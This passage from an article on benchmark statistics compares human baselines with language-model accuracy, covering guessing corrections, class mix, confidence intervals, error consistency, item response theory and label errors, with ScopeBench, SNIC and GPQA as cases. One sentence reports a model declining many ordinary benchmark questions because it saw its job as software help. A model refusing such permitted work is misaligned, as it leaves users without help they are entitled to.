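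The correction also widens gaps. The workers' 11-point lead becomes 0.22 of the distance from chance to a perfect score with two options, but 0.13 with six. If every item has the same number of options, the correction cannot change who is ahead.

If the number of options varies between items, researchers can correct for guessing on each item separately, as *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about audiovisual art, does. A right answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer loses 1 point on a two-option item but only 0.2 on a six-option item, so guessing averages zero on both. Wrong answers on two-option items therefore lower the score more. On a test with 50 items of each kind, someone who gets all the two-option items and 20 of the six-option items right scores 0.64, while someone who gets 30 two-option items and 40 six-option items right scores 0.48, although both have an accuracy of 70%.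 Researchers who use this correction should also report plain accuracy for each number of options.

Always giving the most common answer can beat chance, so *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) compares models with this fixed answer as well as with random choice. If the clean mug were right in 70 of the hundred items, the fixed answer would score one point below the workers and ten above the model. Plain accuracy would then be a bad way to compare the workers with the model. The model might still be using the scenes, because a model that weighs each case can miss items that the fixed answer gets right.

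### The mix of norms in ScopeBench

The mix of labels matters even more when people and models face different mixes, as they did on ScopeBench. Liang and colleagues gave 21 models four tasks based on the same norms:

1. Label the norm as universal or local.
2. Choose where it comes from, given four countries, "universal" and "none of the above".
3. Say yes or no to each of the four countries separately.
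4. Assess a statement that misrepresents the norm's reach, for instance by presenting a local custom as everyone's duty.

Two trained annotators with a background in cross-cultural language research labelled 100 norms to provide a human baseline for the first task. Their adjudicated answers were 94.0% accurate. GPT-4.1 scored 77.1%, so the gap seems to be about 17 points.

The human sample contained 50 universal and 50 local norms, while 70.7% of the norms in the models' set were local. GPT-4.1 was right about 96.6% of the local norms and only 30.0% of the universal ones. Its score on the full set is 0.707 × 96.6 + 0.293 × 30.0 = 77.1%. On an even split it would score (96.6 + 30.0) / 2 = 63.3%, and the gap between human and model accuracy would grow to about 31 points.

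The second figure is GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing a human or machine judge to grade models' outputs, because plain accuracy changes with the mix of classes even if the judge's accuracy on each class stays the same. They show that it is equivalent to Youden's J, an older statistic that adds the two class accuracies and subtracts 1. For GPT-4.1, J is 0.27, the same as its balanced accuracy after correction for guessing.

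The table applies the same calculation to six of the models.

| Model | Universal norms right (%) | Local norms right (%) | Accuracy on the full set (%) | Accuracy on an even split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 97.4 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 95.8 | 93.3 | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.8 | 94.5 | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.1 | 98.9 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
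| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 96.6 | 77.1 | 63.3 |

The full set inflates the scores of models that lean towards answering "local". DeepSeek-V3 leans slightly the other way, and it scores just below people on the full set but just above them on an even split. The even split makes the comparison fair, but it is no more natural than the original mix, and it would be unnecessary if a paper reported people's accuracy on each class.

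The 94.0% is also an adjudicated score, not a typical person's. The two annotators' kappa was 0.78. If both used the two labels about equally often, they agreed on about 89 norms and disagreed on 11, with exactly one of them right each time they disagreed. If the adjudicator always sided with the one who was right, both annotators were right on 83 norms and they averaged about 88.5%. If the adjudicator sided with the right one only five times, they averaged 94.5%. Their average was therefore between those figures, so GPT-5.4 could have scored above or below it.

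### The same norms in a different format

Models can treat a universal norm as local, or a local norm as universal. Which error they made more often depended on how Liang and colleagues asked the question.

| Task | GPT-4.1, universal norms treated as local (%) | GPT-4.1, local norms treated as universal (%) | Llama 4 Maverick, universal as local (%) | Llama 4 Maverick, local as universal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
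| Label the norm | 70.0 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Choose among six options | 19.5 | 5.4 | 18.4 | 1.8 |
| Judge one country at a time | 0.2 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 33.0 |

When labelling norms, no model treated more than 7.6% of local norms as universal, but models treated up to 70% of universal norms as local. When judging one country at a time, all 21 models made the second kind of error more often. Liang and colleagues attribute the change to the options shown. A list of four countries, for example, makes models more likely to name one even if the norm is universal.

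Part of the reversal comes from the scoring. In the yes-or-no task, a model "treats a local norm as universal" if it answers yes for any of three wrong countries, though a yes for one wrong country is a much weaker claim than that the norm binds everyone. A model that answered no for every country would make neither error. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of the second error, 3.0% against 8% for people, but it also rejected the correct country for 77.6% of the local norms.

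Whether people or models are better at recognising the reach of norms can depend on the format. Llama 4 Maverick beat people at labelling norms, scoring 97.7% on the full set and 98.2% on an even split. But people did better with six options, getting 92% of universal norms and 78% of local ones right, compared with 81.6% and at most 67.5% for Maverick.

Researchers must also decide how to score a refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to 14.6% of the six-option questions, often replying that its job was to help with software. Liang and colleagues keep such responses in the total but do not count them as errors. Haiku named a wrong country for 12.0% of local norms, which looks level with people's 12%, but its figure is that low partly because it often named no country at all. If a model has to answer, a refusal should count as an error.

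### How uncertain the gap is

With 94 right answers out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval for people's accuracy runs from about 87.5% to 97.2%. Wilson intervals suit small samples. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 89.3% to 98.7%. For a perfect score of 100 out of 100, that formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that people could never miss an item. The Wilson interval for the same score starts at 96.3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which the familiar formula fails on small test sets, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

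DeepSeek-V3's lead of 0.7 points over people is therefore not evidence that it is more accurate. GPT-4.1 does trail people, by about 24 to 34 points after allowing for sampling error in both sets of norms.

These intervals account for uncertainty from sampling the norms but not from sampling the annotators, so the interval for 94 out of 100 is the same whether two annotators or two hundred produced the answers.

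Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, measured the uncertainty that comes from the people as well as from the questions. Five people and more than 20 models answered 37 questions about cases from a detective board game. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 3 and the average person scored 1.43, which put GPT-4.1 at an estimated 53rd percentile of people. The researchers then used a bootstrap, in which they redrew the people, the questions or the model's repeated runs at random, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, and recalculated the percentile each time.

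| What they redrew | 95% interval for GPT-4.1's percentile |
|---|---|
| The model's runs | 45 to 61 |
| The questions | 34 to 71 |
| The people | 1 to 82 |
| All three | 0 to 91 |

GPT-4.1 could be anywhere from worse than almost everyone to better than nine people in ten. Adding questions would have reduced this uncertainty only a little, because most of it comes from having only five people. GPT-5 outscored all five, so its estimated percentile of 98 had a much narrower interval, from 86 to 100. Both intervals assume that people's scores follow a bell curve, and five scores are too few to confirm that.

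Another way to account for the sampling of both people and items is to use a statistical model in which each answer depends on who gave it and on the item. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used such a model to compare people and language models on a grammar test in several languages, treating participants and items as "crossed random factors". The uncertainty around the estimated difference then covers new people and new items, not only those in the study.

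### Why both sides should answer the same items

Human accuracy can depend heavily on which items are included. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks meant to be easy for people, four people attempted each of 315 candidate tasks and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved. The same answers were 90.8% correct both on the 251 remaining tasks and on the 136 tasks in the final benchmark. A model tested on the final benchmark should therefore be compared with the 90.8% figure. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the tasks and to measure human accuracy. Four new people would miss some tasks that the first four happened to solve.

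Papers that test people on only some of the items sometimes check whether those items represent the rest. *TASE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, gave people 200 items per task and models 1,000, and found that scores on the 200 were close to scores on the full set. It also compared people's average on the 200 with the best models' scores on the 1,000, found no significant difference, and took this to confirm that the sample represents human performance. But that comparison doesn't separate whether the sample is representative from whether people and models perform equally well. If the 200 items happened to be easy, people's average on them could match the models' scores even if people would do worse than the models on the full set. It is simpler to report the models' scores on the 200 items that people answered. Liang and colleagues could likewise score their models on the 100 norms that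 their annotators labelled, which would also remove the difference in class mix.

Using the same items also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. Suppose an office worker gets 71 of 100 items right and a model gets 60 right. If they answered different items, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2 to 24 points, so the model might be better. If they answered the same items, and only the worker was right on 14 and only the model on 3, the interval runs from about 3 to 19 points. This second interval uses a method by Bonett and Price, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends for paired right-or-wrong answers. It is narrower because the worker and the model were both right or both wrong on the other 83 items. If their errors were unrelated, only one of them would be right on about 46 items instead of 17, and the interval would be almost as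 wide as with different items.

### Error consistency

Two answerers can have equal scores but make completely different errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed error consistency, a measure of how far two answerers succeed and fail on the same items beyond what would be expected from their accuracies alone.

The calculation needs both answerers' results on every item. Say a person and a model each get 70% right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the items and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they match on 58% by chance. Error consistency is kappa applied to these matches:

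(observed matches − chance matches) / (1 − chance matches)

If they match on 90% of the items, error consistency is (0.90 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.76. If they match on 60%, it is 0.05. The table shows what this means for 100 items.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Barely shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 65 | 50 |
| Only the person right | 21 | 5 | 20 |
| Only the model right | 21 | 5 | 20 |
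| Both wrong | 9 | 25 | 10 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

In the middle column, 25 of the model's 30 misses are on items that the person also missed. Both may have missed them because the items are hard, but the labels may also be wrong, since anyone who correctly answers a mislabeled item is marked wrong. In the last column, the matching scores of 70% are a coincidence. The person's accuracy gives a fair idea of how hard the benchmark is for people, but it is almost useless for predicting which items the model will miss.

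Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency as a rate of copying. For two equally accurate answerers, a value of 0.76 is what would result if one copied the other's success or failure on 76% of the items and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The error consistency between people was 0.331 on average. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain. A model whose error consistency with people was 0.33 would match a person about as well as another person does, so an author should always report the consistency between people too.

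Shared errors do not prove that people and models use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues note that two sorting algorithms can return identical lists by different steps. People and models can likewise give the same label for different reasons, which is why *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) collected rationales from both. The measure of shared errors also ignores which wrong answer each side gave, so it cannot show whether a model that fails Wason's task chooses the same wrong cards as people. Three of the models in Abe and colleagues' study did so on one problem.

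### When error consistency misleads

Error consistency can't be high if the two accuracies are far apart. On an evenly split set of 100 norms from ScopeBench, GPT-4.1 would miss about 37 and people missed 6, so at least 31 of the model's misses must be on norms that people got right. Even if the model also missed all six that people missed, the most overlap possible, error consistency would be only 0.20. If either the model or people made no errors, it would be zero regardless of the other's errors.

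Kappa also becomes unreliable when people and models are both nearly always right. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, for example, two raters checked whether 100 edited posts were acceptable and agreed on 94 of them, but their kappa was −0.02. One rater approved 99% of the posts and the other 95%, so they would have agreed on about 94% by chance. On a benchmark where people and models both score 97%, a kappa near zero is no evidence that they find different items hard.

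Small samples also make these estimates imprecise. With 100 items, the 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the value of 0.76 and −0.2 to 0.3 for 0.05. These intervals are narrow enough to tell the two cases apart but too wide to rank similar models. Klein and colleagues found that the interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They advise using at least 1,000 items, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. When they reanalysed 52 image networks, people still resembled one another more than the networks resembled people, but the intervals of neighbouring networks overlapped.

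### Evidence from language models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on short everyday scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but both people and models often missed this. People averaged 71%, which is 42% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

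Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people to find out whether the errors were just lapses. Later in the session, the researchers repeated the questions each person had missed. People tended to repeat their errors, and accuracy on the first and second showings correlated at 0.60. The modest human accuracy therefore reflects something about the scenes as well as momentary inattention.

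The model that best matched people, Gemma 4 12B, scored only 61%. Its performance correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question form, though it matched people less closely on single items within a topic. The researchers chose it as the best match among many models, so the correlation is probably somewhat inflated. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% but predicted people's errors less well, partly because a model that seldom errs cannot share many of them.

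*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) compared how five annotators and 35 combinations of model and set-up judged whether the writer was moralising in each of 150 passages. At least 80% of the annotators and at least 80% of the models took opposite sides on only twelve passages. This count leaves out any passage that divided either group more evenly, so it may understate how much people and models disagreed. The researchers conclude that models rely strongly on surface cues, while people also catch subtle or implicit moralising.

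### Estimating how hard each item is

Error consistency compares two answerers at a time. With many answerers, an author can estimate how hard each item is for people and for models, then compare the two lists. The obvious estimate, the share of people who miss the item, depends on who answered it. If only lawyers saw the hardest landlord cases and only tenants saw the rest, the hardest cases could look easy.

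Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, separates the two by estimating the ability of each answerer and the difficulty of each item together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit more ability raises that chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

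A second version multiplies the difference by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong answerers from weak ones. With a discrimination of 2, the person who is one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly instead of 73%. With a discrimination near zero, strong and weak answerers do about equally well. Such an item is worth checking, because its label may be wrong or its wording unclear. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its difficulty estimate is also unstable, because the calculation divides by the discrimination.

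Both versions assume that ability is a single quantity. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing models and items on a map. Of two models with the same overall ability, the one further from an item is less likely to get it right.

A difficulty estimate applies only to the population whose answers it is based on. Estimates from language models therefore cannot replace human ones, and most human baselines are too small to estimate difficulty from. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* had answers from more than 4,000 models for each of its six datasets, while ScopeBench had two annotators and an adjudicator.

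### Whether people and models find the same items hard

The low correlations in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* are weaker evidence than they seem, because its human measures were stand-ins such as school grade, expert ratings and the length of the question or answer, not the share of people who got each item right. The stand-ins were also inconsistent, with the number of reasoning steps correlating with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between a standard difficulty scale for maths competitions and the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 problems. Models generally did worse on problems rated harder, but with many exceptions.

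Studies that use people's actual answers tend to find a moderate link between human and model difficulty. In *The Shared Word*, the mid-sized model Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the Dutch puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 46.8% of those that all three got right. A weaker model, Mistral 7B, showed no clear pattern. With only three judgments per puzzle, however, chance affects which puzzles look hard. If all 200 puzzles had been equally hard for people and the judgments independent, all three judgments would still have been wrong on about 19 puzzles. They were wrong on 43, so some puzzles are harder than others, but those 43 also include puzzles that many people could solve. This noise makes the link look weaker than it is.

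*HUME* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.52 between people's and models' scores on 19 combinations of task and language. The correlation compares scores on whole tasks, so people and models could have more trouble with the same tasks but miss different items within them.

According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much they preserve varies widely between subjects and tests. Models can also rank items correctly and still misjudge how hard they are overall. Ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil.

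Disagreement between people is an even poorer guide to which questions are hard for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies in which language models graded pupils' short answers. Human disagreement on a question did not reliably mean that models graded it badly, and models had trouble with some questions that people graded consistently. The paper recommends using agreement between people to check label quality, not to predict how a model will do.

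## Interpreting modest accuracy on both sides

Agreement between people is also useful when both people and models score modestly. A score of 60% on the mug items could mean that the scenes are hard, that they leave something out, or that some labels are wrong. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in people's answers, or a different result when the author changes the test.

### Rival explanations and their signs

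| Explanation | Sign |
|---|---|
| The task is hard | Experts, more time or better pay raise accuracy |
| The items are ambiguous | People disagree with one another, and experts do no better |
| The labels are wrong | People agree with one another against the label |
| The items leave out information | Accuracy jumps when the author supplies it |
| Participants were careless | Their errors look random, and they fail attention checks |
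| Easy items sit beside undecidable ones | Accuracy is high on some items and near chance on the rest |

An author can look for wrong labels in the existing answers by comparing how often two people agree with each other and how often they match the label. If 40% of the mug labels are wrong and everyone picks the correct mug, two people agree on every item but match only 60% of the labels. If the scenes are ambiguous, with 60% of people choosing the clean mug and 20% choosing each dirty one, two people agree on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the items. They also agree on 44% if the scenes are hard and the 40% of people who miss the decisive detail pick a dirty mug at random. When agreement is low, wrong labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of modest accuracy, but the cause could still be difficulty or ambiguity. To distinguish these, the author has to find out whether experts or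 people given more time do better.

*HUME* includes a task of this kind, in which people sorted short texts by emotion. They matched 45.8% of the labels and agreed with one another on 52.1% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.39. The two percentages are close, so wrong labels probably do not explain most of the misses. In one text, the writer complains about having to find customers' stupid jokes funny, which could reasonably be labelled sadness, anger or surprise. *HUME* attributes the results to ambiguity rather than human limits, and recommends improving or dropping tasks with a kappa below 0.4. But the study had only two annotators and at most 48 texts for this task, and it did not test whether specialists or slower readers would do better, so it has not ruled out difficulty as a cause.

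*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used experts. The task is to choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, for example whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, and three lexicographers independently judged each one. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the researchers changed 211 labels and removed 56 items as unanswerable. The lexicographers' kappa on the hard items was still only 0.537.

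Merging closely related senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy, which suggests that many disagreements were over distinctions too fine even for experts. But merging answers can never lower raw accuracy, so the increase is convincing evidence only if agreement corrected for chance, such as kappa, also rises. An author could test this on a moral benchmark by merging "both at fault" with "the writer is at fault" and checking whether kappa rises.

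A label can be correct even when people agree on a different answer, as they do on Wason's abstract card task. If a label follows from a rule, someone has to check the derivation to know whether the label is right.

If accuracy jumps when test-takers are given more information, that is a sign that they lacked information they needed. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simulated communities, such as a café, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as leaving by a particular door. The model joins as a newcomer and spends 200 steps among the other members, seeing a red X on anyone who breaks the norm. It then has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 44.0% of test episodes, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm, not following it.

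That test could fairly hide the norm, because newcomers can work it out from what they see. Based on the best human result for each norm, the human success rate was 88.0%, while the best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 55.3%. There were only about four people per norm, so the best result shows that the norms can be learned but doesn't measure how hard they are for a typical person. But if an item gives no way to work out the missing fact, a similar jump means nobody could have answered the original item reliably.

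Careless participants tend to spread their errors across all the wrong options, on both easy and hard items, and to change their answers when asked the same question again. People who misunderstand a scene usually repeat the same wrong answer.

A moderate average can also come from mixing two kinds of item. Suppose 50 of the mug scenes state what Dana is doing, and 90% of people choose the right mug in each. The other 50 scenes leave this out, and people split evenly among the three mugs. Average accuracy is about 62%, but none of the items is moderately hard, since accuracy is 90% on half of them and about 33% on the rest.

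### Items that nearly every model misses

Authors who want a difficult benchmark often keep the items that models fail, which selects wrong labels as well as hard cases. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that earlier researchers collected from models' failures. Among the images from sources other than the original ImageNet collection, two automated judges both classified 35.6% as mislabelled and left another 22% undecided. Across the whole benchmark, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images with questioned labels. Label error may therefore account for nearly half of the benchmark's apparent remaining difficulty.

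Sometimes only a minority of the items that models miss are defective. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images and found 695 that all of them missed. A manual check confirmed that 27.8% of these were defective, with a wrong or debatable answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) describes a competition on judging how similar stories are. The organisers rechecked items that most systems had missed and found no clear label errors, only highly ambiguous items. Two teams also had people relabel samples, and these people agreed only weakly, with alphas of 0.313 and 0.32. An item that every model misses is worth rechecking, but the failure alone does not show what is wrong with it.

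It helps to know which models miss the item. If an item is hard but its label is right, stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones. If the label is wrong, stronger models match it less often, because they are more likely to find the true answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test. They added a floor and a ceiling to the formula for the chance of a right answer:

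P(match) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

The ceiling is the chance that an extremely able model matches the label. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0, and compared how well the two versions explained the models' answers. If a ceiling of 0 fits better, the label is suspect.

They tried this on 114 models and almost 21,000 items, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were judged to have wrong labels. Counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label did nearly as well, at 91.5%, and an author can do that in a spreadsheet. In both cases, however, other strong models judged which labels were wrong, and GPT-5.4 combined their judgments. If strong models make the same mistake, neither the test nor the check on it will reveal that mistake.

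The test needs particular care with labels that record a community's judgment. If stronger models are more forgiving than a forum's members, they will reject the forum's harsher verdicts more often than weaker models do, and the test will flag labels that accurately report the forum's opinion.

### How people and models scored on SNIC

The SNIC benchmark, the source of the mug request, shows how hard it can be to apply these signs to published results. Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 short scenes, each with a setting, five to seven objects and a vague request to a robot, such as "hand me the spatula". A social norm was supposed to determine which object the speaker meant. They paid 210 people recruited online $1.00 each for a five-minute session of six scenes. Participants ticked one or more objects and explained their choice, and each scene received nine or ten responses. The researchers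 then kept only the 51 scenes in which the intended object won or tied the vote.

The table gives people's responses on those 51 scenes.

| Norm | Scenes | Chose only the intended object (%) | Chose it with others (%) | Missed it (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve with clean items | 16 | 58.6 | 33.1 | 8.3 | 0.22 |
| Clean what is dirty | 10 | 48.9 | 34.1 | 17.0 | 0.17 |
| Cook with clean tools | 6 | 57.9 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 0.07 |
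| Don't serve with decorative items | 2 | 52.9 | 29.4 | 17.6 | −0.11 |
| Don't clean items in use | 2 | 64.7 | 23.5 | 11.8 | −0.11 |
| Hazards first when cleaning | 4 | 37.1 | 42.9 | 20.0 | 0.03 |
| Hazards first in general | 3 | 41.4 | 34.5 | 24.1 | −0.07 |
| Hazards before dirty items | 3 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 18.5 | −0.06 |
| Dirty items on the floor before books | 5 | 31.1 | 40.0 | 28.9 | −0.01 |

Converting the percentages back into counts gives 460 responses. People chose only the intended object in 230 of them (50%), chose it along with others in 156 (34%) and missed it in 74 (16%). The eleven models tested on the same 51 scenes averaged 53% accuracy, ranging from 39% to 69%. Abrams and colleagues do not make this pooled comparison, which is calculated here from their published tables.

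People and models appear equally accurate only because the 50% figure for people counts a response as wrong if it includes a second object. If every response that included the intended object counted as correct, people would score 84%. A fairer test would make people choose one object. If half of those who ticked the intended object along with others had chosen it, people would have scored 67%. They would have scored as low as the models' 53% only if fewer than one in ten had chosen it.

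The selection of scenes also raises people's scores. Suppose people are evenly divided between two objects in a scene, and nine of them answer. The intended object wins the vote half the time, and when it wins, it gets 64% of the votes on average. A scene that splits people 50/50 therefore appears to have a clear favourite if it passes the filter. The selection did not use the models' answers, so luck does not raise their scores in this way.

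The researchers also dropped 69 of the 120 scenes because another answer got more votes than the one they intended. That could mean the scenes were unclear or that the researchers misjudged the norms. The votes on those scenes would help distinguish these explanations, because people may have agreed on a different object or split among several.

### Two readings of the SNIC scores

Abrams and colleagues conclude that language models lack a strong grasp of implicit social norms. They suggest that people rarely write such norms down, so models seldom encounter them in training. A competing explanation is that in many scenes it is unclear which object the speaker means, so even someone who knows every norm could choose a different one.

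Some of the participants' explanations support the rival reading. One wrote, "Tidying up library books is my assumption so I chose the dictionary." Two other explanations began with "If". These participants were filling in a fact the scene left open. The researchers selected the explanations they quote, so we can't tell how common such guesses were.

Abrams and colleagues would not regard all of this as an objection, because they made the scenes ambiguous on purpose. They wanted to know whether models choose the object that the norm favours even when other readings are possible. That is reasonable to measure, but a model that misses by picking another plausible object has departed from the most popular reading and may still have learned the norm well.

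The human responses also suggest that the question itself caused some of the disagreement. In the last four rows of the table, where the norm concerns what to deal with first, people chose only the intended object 36% of the time and chose it with others 40% of the time. In the first five rows, the figures are 56% and 31%. Someone who ticks both a broken plate and a dirty cup may agree that the hazard comes first but think the speaker wants both cleared away.

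Carelessness cannot explain much of people's modest accuracy. Abrams and colleagues describe no attention checks, so some participants may well have clicked at random. But random clickers would miss the intended object about equally often whatever the norm, whereas participants missed it 8% of the time in the clean-serving scenes and 29% of the time in the library scenes in the last row. Even if all the misses in the clean-serving scenes came from people picking one of six objects at random, only about 10% of responses there would be careless.

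The kappas, none above 0.22, are almost useless as evidence of ambiguity. The researchers coded each response as 1 if the person selected the intended object and 0 if not. Kappa computed on these codes measures whether some scenes get more 1s than others, not whether people agree within a scene. If 90% of people chose the intended object in every scene, kappa would be zero despite wide agreement. *HUME*'s threshold of 0.4 would reject those scenes along with all nine of SNIC's groups. The share of people who chose only the intended object is better evidence of disagreement, although it too depends on the invitation to tick several objects.

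The study tests real difficulty less than it tests the other explanations. It didn't compare ordinary participants with experts or give some participants more time. The scenes are a few lines long and involve mugs, spatulas and library books, so it's unlikely that many people failed to understand them.

More capable models were not visibly more accurate. GPT-4o mini scored 45% on the 51 scenes, while Llama 3 3B, a much smaller model, scored 67%. By Land and Bikel's reasoning, if more capable models do no better, that counts against the explanation that the benchmark is simply hard. But with 51 scenes, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and a comparison of eleven models will usually include a few odd results.

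### What happened when the models received the norms

The main evidence for the researchers' reading comes from a larger set of 9,000 items, with 1,000 for each norm or conflict of norms. Abrams and colleagues generated them from the 51 scenes, using templates that varied the objects and settings. In one item, Jordan is cooking and asks for "the mug", and Taylor stands next to a calculator, a clean mug, two dirty mugs, a pen and a notebook. In 4,000 of the items, the request is simply "pick it up", which does not name a kind of object. The templates determine the gold labels, and no people answered these items.

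Twelve models answered the 9,000 items from a description of the scene and a version of it in formal logic. They answered again with a list of the norms added to the prompt.

| Model | Without the norms (%) | With the norms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.6 | 75.5 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 38.7 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | 12.0 | 26.6 |
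| Average of all twelve | 44 | 71 |

GPT-4.1 missed only about 36 of the 9,000 labels when it had the norms, so the labels almost always follow from the norms and the templates cannot have produced many mistakes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini can also read these scenes and apply a stated norm. Llama 3 3B apparently can't do so reliably, at least in this format. Without the norms, it scored 34% when it saw only the plain description, so the formal logic seems to have lowered its score. The 44% average therefore combines models with different problems.

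Both readings predict the jump, so it is not evidence for one over the other. A model may not have known that people serve drinks in clean mugs and learned the norm from the list, or it may have known the norm and learned from the list which of several sensible considerations the researchers had in mind.

The human responses make the second possibility more likely. The participants had no list, and adults presumably know to serve with clean dishes and pick up broken glass. Yet half of the responses did not single out the intended object. A score of about 50% on these scenes is therefore weak evidence that someone does not know the norms.

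Still, ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the modest accuracy. In the clean-serving scenes, 92% of responses included the intended object, so a model that often chose a dirty plate there would have a real weakness, even if other scenes were ambiguous. Models that did well on cooking with clean tools also tended to do badly when a hazard competed with a dirty item, whereas a general lack of normative knowledge would lower both scores. Perhaps some models favour clean objects and others favour dirty ones, although with twelve models and 36 pairs of norms, a few strong correlations could arise by chance.

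Three inexpensive experiments would separate the readings better:

1. Ask the models directly whether people should serve drinks in clean mugs. A model that says yes and then chooses a dirty one is not ignorant of the norm.
2. Give the list to people as well. If their accuracy also jumps, the original scenes left out something that people needed.
3. Add a fact about the speaker's purpose without mentioning any norm, such as "Jordan is thirsty". If models then choose the clean mug, they already knew the norm and lacked only the fact.

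The choice of models also limits any conclusion. Except for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. GPT-4.1, the strongest, has no score on the 51 scenes that people answered. All the tested models are well behind current ones.

The scores on the two sets of scenes don't show that the larger set is harder. Given only the description, the eleven models that answered both sets averaged 53% on the 51 scenes and 44% on the 9,000 items. Abrams and colleagues attribute the drop to greater variety and more challenging distractors. But the mix of norms also changed. Clean serving makes up 16 of the 51 scenes but only a ninth of the larger set. If each norm counted equally, people's accuracy would fall from 50% to 48% on the same responses. The new mix may have lowered the models' scores too.

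### GPQA

People and models also had modest scores on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, when it came out in November 2023, but there the main cause was that the questions were hard. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. GPT-4 scored 39%, and guessing among the four options would score 25%.

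There were already two signs of difficulty. Expertise nearly doubled people's accuracy, which would not happen if the labels were arbitrary. Experts also recognised some of their errors afterwards. The AI benchmark index labindex.pages.dev lists an expert accuracy of 74% once these clear mistakes are set aside, so at least a quarter of the experts' misses were errors they admitted rather than disagreements with the answer key.

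Later model scores confirmed that most of the questions have answers a good enough reasoner can find, so the human score of 65% was not an upper limit on accuracy. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports a score of 92% for GPT-5.2, against an expert baseline of 70%. By September 2026, the highest score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions.

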